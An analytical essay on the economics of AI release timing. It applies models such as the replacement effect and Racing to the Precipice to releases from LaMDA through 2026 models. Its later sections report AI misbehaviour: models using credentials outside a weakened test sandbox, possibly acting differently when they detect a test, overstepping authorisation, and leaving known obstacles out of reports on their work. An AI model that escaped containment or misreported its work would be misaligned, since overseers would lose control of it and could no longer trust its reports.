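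In an invented example, buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p, and the process cuts the unit cost from 70 to 20. The monopolist's profit rises from 225 to 1,600, a gain of 1,375. An inventor serving the competitive industry has no existing profit to lose, so it gains the full 1,600. If the process cuts the cost only to 50, the monopolist gains 400 and the inventor 600. Arrow proved that the monopolist always gains less, because part of its new profit replaces profit it was already making. The economist Jean Tirole later called this the replacement effect.

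Arrow's reasoning about why firms invent also applies to whether they release what they have built. Google already had LaMDA, so its incentive to release a public chatbot depended on the difference between its profits with one and its profits without one.

The fit is also worse because a chatbot is a new product, not a cheaper way of producing search results. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, Gilbert (2006) points out that a monopolist can sell a new product alongside the old one and sometimes earns more from the pair than a newcomer could from the new one alone. Arrow's ranking therefore holds for new products only under further conditions, for example that the new product makes the old one obsolete, which chatbots had not done to Google's search engine by 2025. *Product Innovation Incentives* models two competing products and finds that a monopolist has more reason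 to innovate than a newcomer if and only if the new product is better. LaMDA was worse than a search engine at facts, so by that measure Google had the weaker incentive in this model.

Google also lacked the protection that Arrow's monopolist has. Arrow wrote that a firm that cannot keep out rivals with their own inventions should count as closer to competition than monopoly. Google had published the transformer, and OpenAI built its models on it. Arrow also thought that no law could make information fully private, and that people carry it with them when they change jobs. De Freitas and Shazeer did so when they left Google to found Character Technologies.

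He did see one advantage in size. Research is risky and companies can't insure against its failure, but a large corporation can run many small projects and absorb the losses from those that fail. Google could easily have absorbed the failure of Meena, which began with part-time volunteers. A scandal after releasing the chatbot would have been harder to absorb, because it would have damaged the name on every Google product, however small the project.

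### Bidding to keep a newcomer out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached a different result in 1982 by letting a newcomer compete for the invention. They assumed that whoever spends most on research is certain to win a patent, that the patent never expires, and that there is no other way into the market.

Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but it and the newcomer would each earn 40 if the newcomer won the patent. The newcomer will spend up to 40 to win. The monopolist will spend up to 60 to avoid falling from 100 to 40. It outbids the newcomer because two competing firms earn less between them than one monopolist does. If the invention makes the old product worthless, this advantage disappears, since the newcomer would then become the monopolist.

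Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery's result holds only if nobody can sell the patent afterwards. Otherwise, the firm that is better at research wins it. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropped the assumption that the biggest spender is certain to win. When spending only improves the chances, the established firm invests less than its challenger and usually loses. According to Gilbert's survey, her result also has limits, because an established firm may invest more than twice as much as a newcomer if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one.

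The 1982 model, which implies that Google would have hurried to be first, fits chatbots poorly because there was no patent to win, and releasing LaMDA would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. An early release might even have helped Google's rivals. *Competition and Innovation* lists as one of its principles that a firm has more incentive to innovate when doing so discourages rivals from investing. ChatGPT had the opposite effect, since it showed every large laboratory how many people wanted such a product. If Google had shown them that in 2021, they would probably have spent more and moved faster.

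Salant's point about selling the invention is more relevant. An established firm that expects it can buy what it missed has less reason to rush. In 2024, Google paid to license Character's technology and rehired both founders.

### Disruption

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave a less mathematical explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He thought good managers lose markets by listening to their best customers. A new product is often worse at what those customers value, and its first market is too small to interest a large company. Newcomers sell it to other people, improve it, and eventually take the original customers.

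His main evidence came from computer disk drives, which makers kept shrinking. One case closely resembles Google's. By 1985 engineers at Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives, had built working 3.5-inch ones. Seagate's customers wanted more storage, not a smaller drive, and the company shelved the project. Former employees of Seagate and a competitor then founded Conner Peripherals, which sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers. Seagate released its own 3.5-inch drive in 1988.

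Google judged chatbots by the accuracy it expected of search, as Seagate judged its small drives by the storage it expected of larger ones. But the managers Christensen studied turned products down because their customers did not want them, and Google never asked its customers about chatbots. ChatGPT also did not begin in a small market that a large firm could reasonably ignore.

The theory has also done poorly when others checked it. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked industry experts about 77 of the examples Christensen and a co-author had used, and reported in 2015 that only 9% fitted every part of his account. The theory describes what happened to Google better than it predicts which firms will lose out to newcomers.

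### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that releasing a chatbot is worth 10 to any company and carries a 20% chance of a scandal. An established firm would lose 100 in a scandal, while a newcomer, with little reputation at stake, would lose only 5. The established firm would also lose 5 in existing business.

- Incumbent: 10 − (0.2 × 100) − 5 = −15
- Entrant: 10 − (0.2 × 5) = +9

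The established firm holds back its chatbot while the newcomer releases one, though both may agree on how likely a scandal is. The established firm's caution therefore need not come from better judgement or a stronger conscience.

Now suppose that, once the entrant has released, the incumbent would lose 20 in customers and investors' confidence by waiting. Releasing is still worth −15, which is better than −20, so the incumbent releases, even though its chance of a scandal is still 20%.

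With the same figures, the incumbent releases only if the chance of a scandal is below 5% before the entrant moves, or below 25% afterwards. Google's lower bar for fairness after ChatGPT's launch fits this pattern. The entrant would release even if a scandal were certain, because it would still come out 5 ahead.

Fear of scandal is enough to stop the incumbent's release, since its result would be −10 even without the lost old business. If a scandal cost it only 5, as it does the entrant, it would release despite the lost business, with a result of +4. Scandal matters more than lost business here because of the numbers chosen for the example. If the chatbot had threatened 15 of old business instead of 5, that loss would also have been enough to stop the release. Nobody outside Google knows the real figures, and its executives may never have estimated them.

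An incumbent that knows an entrant is about to release should release first. If q is the chance that an entrant will release soon, the incumbent loses 20q on average by waiting and 15 by releasing, so it should wait only while q is below 75%. On these numbers, Google's refusals to release made sense if its executives thought a successful rival was unlikely. Almost everyone thought so before November 2022, including OpenAI's own staff.

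Google's leaders may also have thought that releasing second would do little harm. Fox Business reports that in February 2023 Pichai told employees by email that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. Gemini's later success suggests he had a point, though by then Google had stopped holding back its chatbots.

### Races in which everyone can lose

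The example treats a scandal as the releasing company's problem. Some dangers fall on everybody, and two models from Oxford deal with those.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

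A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability, including its own, can work out how careful to be. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against that, it adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases, among n teams, that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e n)

or at complete safety if that number is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. If differences in ability matter a great deal (a high µ), skimping gains little and teams take more care.

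Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own abilities, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Race | Nobody knows any abilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

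"Racing to the Precipice", a paper that models a race to build AI, reaches the surprising result that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns a rival is close has reason to cut its precautions, while a team without that knowledge has to weigh all the possibilities. When every team knows every team's capability, a large lead lets the winner be cautious, because its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1.

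Google behaved somewhat like that leader, taking its time while it believed it was far ahead and relaxing its standards once it had lost the lead. OpenAI reportedly hurried in response to the false rumour about Anthropic, which also fits the finding about information.

The stakes in the model are higher than they were for chatbots in 2022, however. In the model, a disaster ruins every team equally, while the failures of Tay and Bing embarrassed mainly Microsoft. The model also allows only one winner, but Google released Bard after ChatGPT and later caught up. It better describes a race to build systems that could cause a catastrophe, which is what Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

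Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, removed the rivalry altogether. They imagined several people who all want the common good and who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the action's value, with random errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person then decides for everybody. If the action's true value is V, which is negative, and F gives the probability that an error falls below a given size, the chance that at least one of N people acts is

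P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Even if nobody is reckless or greedy, one person deciding alone will mistakenly act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should share what they know, vote, or act only on a clearly positive estimate. If the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for that estimate is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

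Chatbot makers had their own interests at stake, and their errors were not independent, since they read the same papers and remembered the same scandals. A company can also withdraw a chatbot, which makes a mistake less harmful, though it cannot easily undo the effect on its competitors. The biggest problem with applying the unilateralist's curse here is that it exists only when the action is harmful. If ChatGPT did more good than harm, it was an advantage that several companies could release a chatbot, because a single timid company could not keep the technology from the public.

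Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history poses a similar problem for their argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Much that people now regard as progress also began with someone acting alone. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission to argue against the paper. Bostrom and colleagues had already suggested that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have been useful only because people used to be too obedient.

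The model also works in reverse. When any one of several people can block an action, the most pessimistic of them decides. Suppose four offices in a company must each approve a chatbot whose true value is +1, and each judges it separately with the same random errors as before. At least one will refuse about half the time. Google's offices talked to one another, so its odds of approval would have been better, but a proposal to release LaMDA had to get past reviewers, a council of executives and Pichai. A company is less likely to release when more people inside it can say no, but the chance that at least one company will release rises with the number of companies.

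### The timing rule

The public receives a technology from whichever company gets there first. If R is the date on which a company has a good enough system and H is its release lag, the public's date is

T = the earliest R + H over all companies

One company's caution delays a technology's public release only while no other company is both ready and willing to release it. The delay is at most the time from when the cautious company is ready to when any company first releases the technology, and it is zero if another company released it before the cautious one was ready.

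OpenAI set the date for a general assistant on 30 November 2022, 65 months after Google's researchers published the transformer. Google's possible share depends on when it had a good enough chatbot:

| If this was good enough | Google's caution cost at most | Share of the 65 months |
|---|---|---|
| Meena, January 2020 | 34 months | 52% |
| LaMDA as announced, May 2021 | 18 months | 28% |
| LaMDA as published, January 2022 | 10 months | 15% |

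These are upper limits, because Google would still have needed time to prepare a launch had it been willing. It needed sixteen weeks for Bard when it was in a hurry, and subtracting those leaves about 30, 14 and 6 months. LaMDA was clearly behind ChatGPT as a general assistant, so Google's refusals may have directly caused almost no delay for that kind of product.

The delay may have been much shorter for casual conversation. In April 2020, three months after Google described Meena, Facebook released BlenderBot, a chatbot with up to 9.4 billion parameters, for anyone to download. Facebook's own raters preferred BlenderBot's conversations to those Google had published from Meena. A researcher with powerful graphics chips therefore waited about three months for a chatbot like Meena. Most people could not have run BlenderBot at home, so they waited until 2022.

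The rule simplifies by treating the companies as independent. Google's papers helped its rivals get ready sooner, which shortened the wait for a public chatbot even though Google held back its own. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, other companies would probably have held back their models for less time, as Google did after ChatGPT.

### What the other laboratories did in 2022

Meta, formerly Facebook, was an established firm that did not wait. On 5 August 2022 it released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters and could search the web. Within days it had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, claimed that Donald Trump was still president and criticised Mark Zuckerberg. Meta left it running and reported that users had flagged about 0.1% of its replies as inappropriate.

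BlenderBot 3 brought Meta some mocking headlines but no visible loss of business. This was evidence, in the same month that Google opened AI Test Kitchen, that a scandal over a labelled demonstration might harm a large company much less than Google feared. Meta also had less to lose than Google, since a chatbot did not threaten the advertising on its social networks. But few people kept using BlenderBot 3, even though it was early and free, which makes it harder to believe that any chatbot Google released in 2021 would have had ChatGPT's success.

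Meta was less patient with Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, which it put online on 15 November 2022 and promoted as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users soon got it to produce fluent articles with invented findings and references, including one on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down after three days. ChatGPT appeared less than two weeks later and also invented references, but it became very popular. OpenAI had presented it as a general assistant and warned users that its answers could be wrong, whereas scientists judged Galactica by the standards of a reference work. The two cases suggest that the scale of a scandal depended on what a company had promised as well as on the company's size.

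Anthropic was a newcomer but held back its chatbot, contrary to the invented example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had an early version of the chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT appeared and did not release it. NDTV reported that he feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

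Amodei benefits from the story, because Anthropic markets itself on safety. But the forum review of Mallaby's biography supports his account of the unreleased chatbot, and Anthropic had no search business that would explain its restraint. He was weighing a drawback that the example leaves out, the effect of a release on everyone else's behaviour. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, Anthropic was trying to keep a race from starting.

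Anthropic's restraint did not succeed. By Amodei's account, "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were, and only one of them had to act. If Claude was ready at some point in 2022, the restraint delayed the public's access to such a chatbot by less than eleven months, and perhaps by only a few. It may have hastened ChatGPT's release, since OpenAI hurried because of a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

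Even OpenAI nearly held back its chatbot. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes in early 2023 that nobody there had been "that enamored" of it. In the autumn of 2022 the company decided to shelve the chatbot and build assistants for particular fields, but it returned to the chatbot in November after those assistants failed to impress its own staff. The night before the launch, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked ChatGPT ten hard questions and considered only about half the answers acceptable, according to colleagues who described the test on OpenAI's podcast in 2025.

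These doubts were more about usefulness than danger, and a company with little to lose could launch despite them. OpenAI was more careful with GPT-4, its better model, which it finished training in August 2022 and then held for seven months of testing and adjustment. So when ChatGPT launched, OpenAI too had a stronger system that the public could not use. If OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT for good, the next release would probably have been its own GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months later. Anthropic was unwilling to go first, and Google was not yet under pressure.

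## 2024 to 2026: how release decisions have changed

Google's greater willingness to release AI products outlasted the emergency of early 2023. Its fear of embarrassment never fully returned, even after it had caught up, and both Google and its rivals kept releasing products that made mistakes in public. In 2026, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted or shelved their most capable models because they feared that criminals would misuse them or that the models would go beyond their instructions.

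### Launching first and repairing later

In February 2024 Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini. That month, when users asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, Gemini drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and on 22 February Google stopped it from drawing people. Prabhakar Raghavan explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google had withheld Imagen in 2022 over the opposite fault, too little variety in the people it drew, and it overcorrected with Gemini, which was already on the market. Google let Gemini draw people again in late August, starting with paying subscribers.

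On 14 May 2024 Google put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of search results for everyone in the United States. Executives had feared wrong answers in search more than anywhere else, and errors soon appeared. One summary suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, and another recommended eating a small rock every day. The glue came from an old joke on Reddit and the rock from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google left the summaries running, and Elizabeth Reid, by then the head of search, wrote on 30 May that the company had made more than a dozen technical changes, including less use of satire and forum posts. She added that the summaries had broken Google's content policies in fewer than one in seven million distinct queries. That figure is a poor measure of accuracy, because a summary can be false without breaking a content policy.

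Either episode would have confirmed the executives' worst fears in 2021. By 2024 they dealt with embarrassments after launch, by pausing or repairing the function involved.

Safety documents also lagged behind releases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, on 25 March 2025, and published the model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, 22 days later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, as it had said of Bard, and that it had tested the model for safety. According to Time, Google gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, only after the release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google denied this. Nobody has shown that the missing document concealed a danger, but the public used the model for three weeks without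 seeing its test results.

### Looser written rules

Google rewrote its AI Principles on 4 February 2025, replacing the seven objectives and four forbidden uses of the 2018 version with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis announced the change, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

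When Google revised its AI Principles in 2025, most news coverage was about the removal of the ban on weapons, but two smaller edits matter more for releases. Avoiding unfair bias, previously a separate objective, became part of a clause about testing and safeguards, and Google removed the instruction to consider whether a technology was unique. A reviewer could still refuse a release if its benefits did not substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. But Google had released Bard and Gemini under the old wording, so the revision mostly reflected what the company was already doing.

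Companies without a search engine to protect also loosened their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the safeguards a model needs to its measured abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

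This resembles the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice* and is very different from Dario Amodei's restraint with Claude in 2022. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more to read but do not oblige the company to stop.

Noam Shazeer's moves in these years make it less clear that Google's caution drove its talent away. Google brought him back in August 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion, and he led the work on Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. Google had released well over a dozen Gemini models by then, so frustration over unreleased chatbots is an unlikely reason for his second departure and may not have been the only reason for his first.

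### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive work, because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Ordinary users got its capabilities on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable (Bonifacic, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, 2026).

Fable and Mythos have since been one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, explains that the company can offer Fable to everybody because of its safeguards. A classifier blocks high-risk security work, such as writing programs that exploit a security flaw, and most biology research. Other Claude models then answer instead, Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude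 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos.

Google had tried something similar with AI Test Kitchen, which limited LaMDA to talking about dogs. Anthropic's method blocks only the few subjects it considers dangerous, so it has little effect on most users. It still gets in the way of some legitimate users, such as a biologist with an ordinary question. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says the protection is equally strong, but these are the company's own findings.

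Misuse is only one of the worries. Anthropic also gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But the new models' output also mentioned the possibility of a test more often than that of any other recent Claude model. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the 3.1% figure may understate how often Mythos 5.2 would do this elsewhere, and Anthropic concedes that predicting the model's behaviour has become harder.

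OpenAI likewise split access to GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cybersecurity capabilities. The version OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released. Saachi Jain, who leads its work on safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company was also dissatisfied with how the model reported to users on its work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI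 Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

GPT-6.1 is good evidence that caution had returned, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, in the same month that Anthropic released a new Claude model. OpenAI's motive may have been partly self-interested. Test versions of its models had already got into other organisations' systems that summer, and a similar incident through a customer's account would have hurt OpenAI as well as the victim.

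Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It cost programmers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra through the API, and several paid ChatGPT plans included it, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). According to the accompanying safety document, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper sister model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they kept to their users' intentions, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. That sounds much like one of the faults OpenAI had complained of in GPT-6.1. Without GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that its predecessor missed or OpenAI lowered the standard. Google's reviewers created the same doubt in 2022 when they relaxed the fairness score.

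### Gemini 4: two weeks for defenders, then paying customers

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, two days after OpenAI confirmed the delay of GPT-6.1. At first, only members of Google's Fairwind Program could use the model. Google vets these organisations, which defend computer systems, and forbids them to share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that members of the program and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails.

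Google said that Gemini 4 Argon's capabilities required a phased release. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports this, and adds that the company was still adjusting the guardrails with help from early testers and taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. Anthropic had clashed with the government over the rollout of Mythos, and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* suggests that Google wanted to avoid a similar dispute.

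Meena's paper had covered safety in one sentence. Argon's safety report runs to 217 pages, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The report's main finding, as quoted there, is that Google "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching three of the company's thresholds. These cover serious help with cyberattacks, dangerous biological information, and the ability to evade human oversight. Google was therefore adding safeguards before it had established that Argon was near any of the thresholds. Despite the report's length, thezvi could not tell what many of the scores meant, and noticed that Google switched between older models when making comparisons, always in Argon's favor.

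On 13 October, thirteen days after announcing Argon, Google opened it to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans. People on the free plan did not get access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to safety the same day, an improvement on the three-week wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card.

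Gemini 4 Carbon, a more capable version of Argon, followed the same course. Fairwind members got it on 28 October and paying customers on 10 November, again thirteen days later. The terms were these:

- Subscribers needed the Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).
- In Google's search engine they had to be 18 or over and use a personal account, and they had a daily limit.
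- Developers paid $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, rates due to double on 1 December. Google left Carbon out of its free API plan, according to The News' *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers*.
- Eligible scientists could apply for six months of free access to Google's advanced models, and security professionals could apply to Fairwind (Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available* (2026)).

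Of these terms, only the vetting and guardrails are safety precautions. Carbon uses more computing than Argon on the same task because it explores a problem at greater length, and that is enough on its own to explain the price and the daily limit. The two previews also lasted exactly the same length of time, which looks more like a schedule than a wait for a particular result.

Google added Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, both adapted from Carbon. EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) lists them with Carbon as the month's new models. Google thus released three models in nine days, after spending 2020 to 2022 deciding against releasing one. It was still under commercial pressure. Google had dropped an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and was trying to regain ground from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News'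 *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

### Embarrassment and serious harm

The harm feared in 2026 is greater than the earlier worry about an embarrassing reply. Google reports that Argon found a critical vulnerability that exposed personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that earlier leading models had missed it. An attacker with the same tool could have found it first. A company can pause a feature that produces inaccurate images of soldiers, but it cannot recover patients' records once someone has copied them. Users' tolerance of mistakes does not help either, because the victims may never have used the product.

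Release decisions still belong mainly to the company, but more people can now influence them. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council ruled on the company's language models in private. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute and two other outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, test the underlying model before release. Governments can also intervene after release. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. Most other outside controls are voluntary, including the White House accord on internal safeguards that Sundar Pichai signed the day before Google announced Argon.

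Written thresholds make it easier to see when a company has changed its mind, but they don't prevent it from doing so. Thezvi finds the large laboratories' recent decisions reasonable, but objects that the laboratories will not commit themselves in advance and rely more and more on overall judgement, which Google's council also relied on.

So far no rival's release has ended the cyber restrictions the way ChatGPT ended Google's refusals. Astra's release did not lead Anthropic to open Mythos to the public, and neither Argon nor Fable 5.2 led OpenAI to release GPT-6.1. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because these rivals had blocked the dangerous functions in their public versions, whereas ChatGPT was open to anyone. Nobody knows how Google or Anthropic would react if a competitor offered Mythos's security skills to everyone.

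Written policies give some idea of how companies might respond if a rival released a model that could help attackers. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements in that case, and Anthropic's no longer requires it to pause unless it has a big lead over competitors. There is a reasonable argument for following the rival, since withholding a second tool protects fewer people once attackers already have one, and defenders may need it, though a company that only wanted the revenue would make the same argument.

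### Release lags from LaMDA to Gemini 4

The table gives the earliest dated evidence that each model worked inside its company, and the date it reached the public or paying customers. Companies rarely announce when a model became good enough, so most of the lags are minimums.

| Model | Earliest dated evidence | Public or paid access | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 18 May 2021, announced | 21 March 2023, a lightweight version in Bard | 22 months |
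| GPT-4 | August 2022, training finished | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude, first version | Before 30 November 2022, exact date unknown | March 2023 | At least 3 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | 25 March 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, METR tested an early version | 9 June 2026, as Fable, a later model with some functions blocked | At least 10 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned of its cyber abilities | From 3 September 2026, cyber functions blocked | At least 27 days |
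| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026, shelved | None by December 2026 | No release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, already in use by Google staff | 13 October 2026, cyber guardrails on | At least 13 days |

The figures in the last column do not show that release lags shrank from years to days. According to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when Google announced it. They had presumably started some time before.

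Thezvi reports that Argon's knowledge ends in March 2026, so Google cannot have finished training it before then. The lag between the end of training and release was therefore between thirteen days and about seven months. GPT-4's lag of seven months is at the top of that range, so lags may not have changed much since 2022. Both lags are shorter than LaMDA's, which was three times Argon's maximum.

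The table also counts a model as released when some of its functions are blocked. The lag for those functions is much longer. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview's full security skills in April 2026, and eight months later, in December, the public still had no access to skills of that kind in Claude.

### Inferences for forecasts

For ordinary products, a forecaster can assume a release lag of weeks to a few months. Several companies can build them, and since ChatGPT, fear of embarrassment has seldom stopped a release. A large company would now be unlikely to keep a chatbot like LaMDA unreleased for two years, if only because another company would release a similar one first.

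The most dangerous functions of the most capable models may take longer to reach the public. By the timing rule, the release date depends on the first company both able and willing to release them, and in autumn 2026 the three leading laboratories all withheld advanced cyber functions. One willing newcomer, or a freely downloadable model that catches up, would end that wait. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how far behind the less cautious developers are and how long the leaders will keep withholding these functions. The lag also differs between users. Vetted defenders had Argon two weeks before paying customers, who still do not have all of it.

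Forecasts of what AI companies can do themselves need another date, because their employees work with models before customers can buy them. The size of the gap depends on the speed of progress. Suppose that the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every D months, and that the public gets each model H months after staff do. Then the tasks that the best internal model can handle are longer than the public model's by a factor of

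2^(H/D)

With a doubling time of four months, a two-week lag gives a factor of 1.09, which hardly matters, while a seven-month lag gives a factor of 3.4. The two ends of the range for Argon therefore imply very different things about what Google had internally in the autumn of 2026, and no published date shows which end is closer to the truth.

This matters most for predictions about AI research, since the early users include the people who build the next model. Google says that Argon helped raise the number of code changes its software agents submitted by more than 35%, while the number that engineers had to reverse fell by nearly a third. However, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly from end to end and that people remained involved. Google has an interest in making the first claim to customers and the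 second to regulators, but both can be true, because writing code faster doesn't necessarily make experiments finish sooner.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and described it as the first model with that rating it had released to outsiders. This leaves open whether an unreleased model had already reached that level, and forecasters will depend on OpenAI to disclose whether one had.
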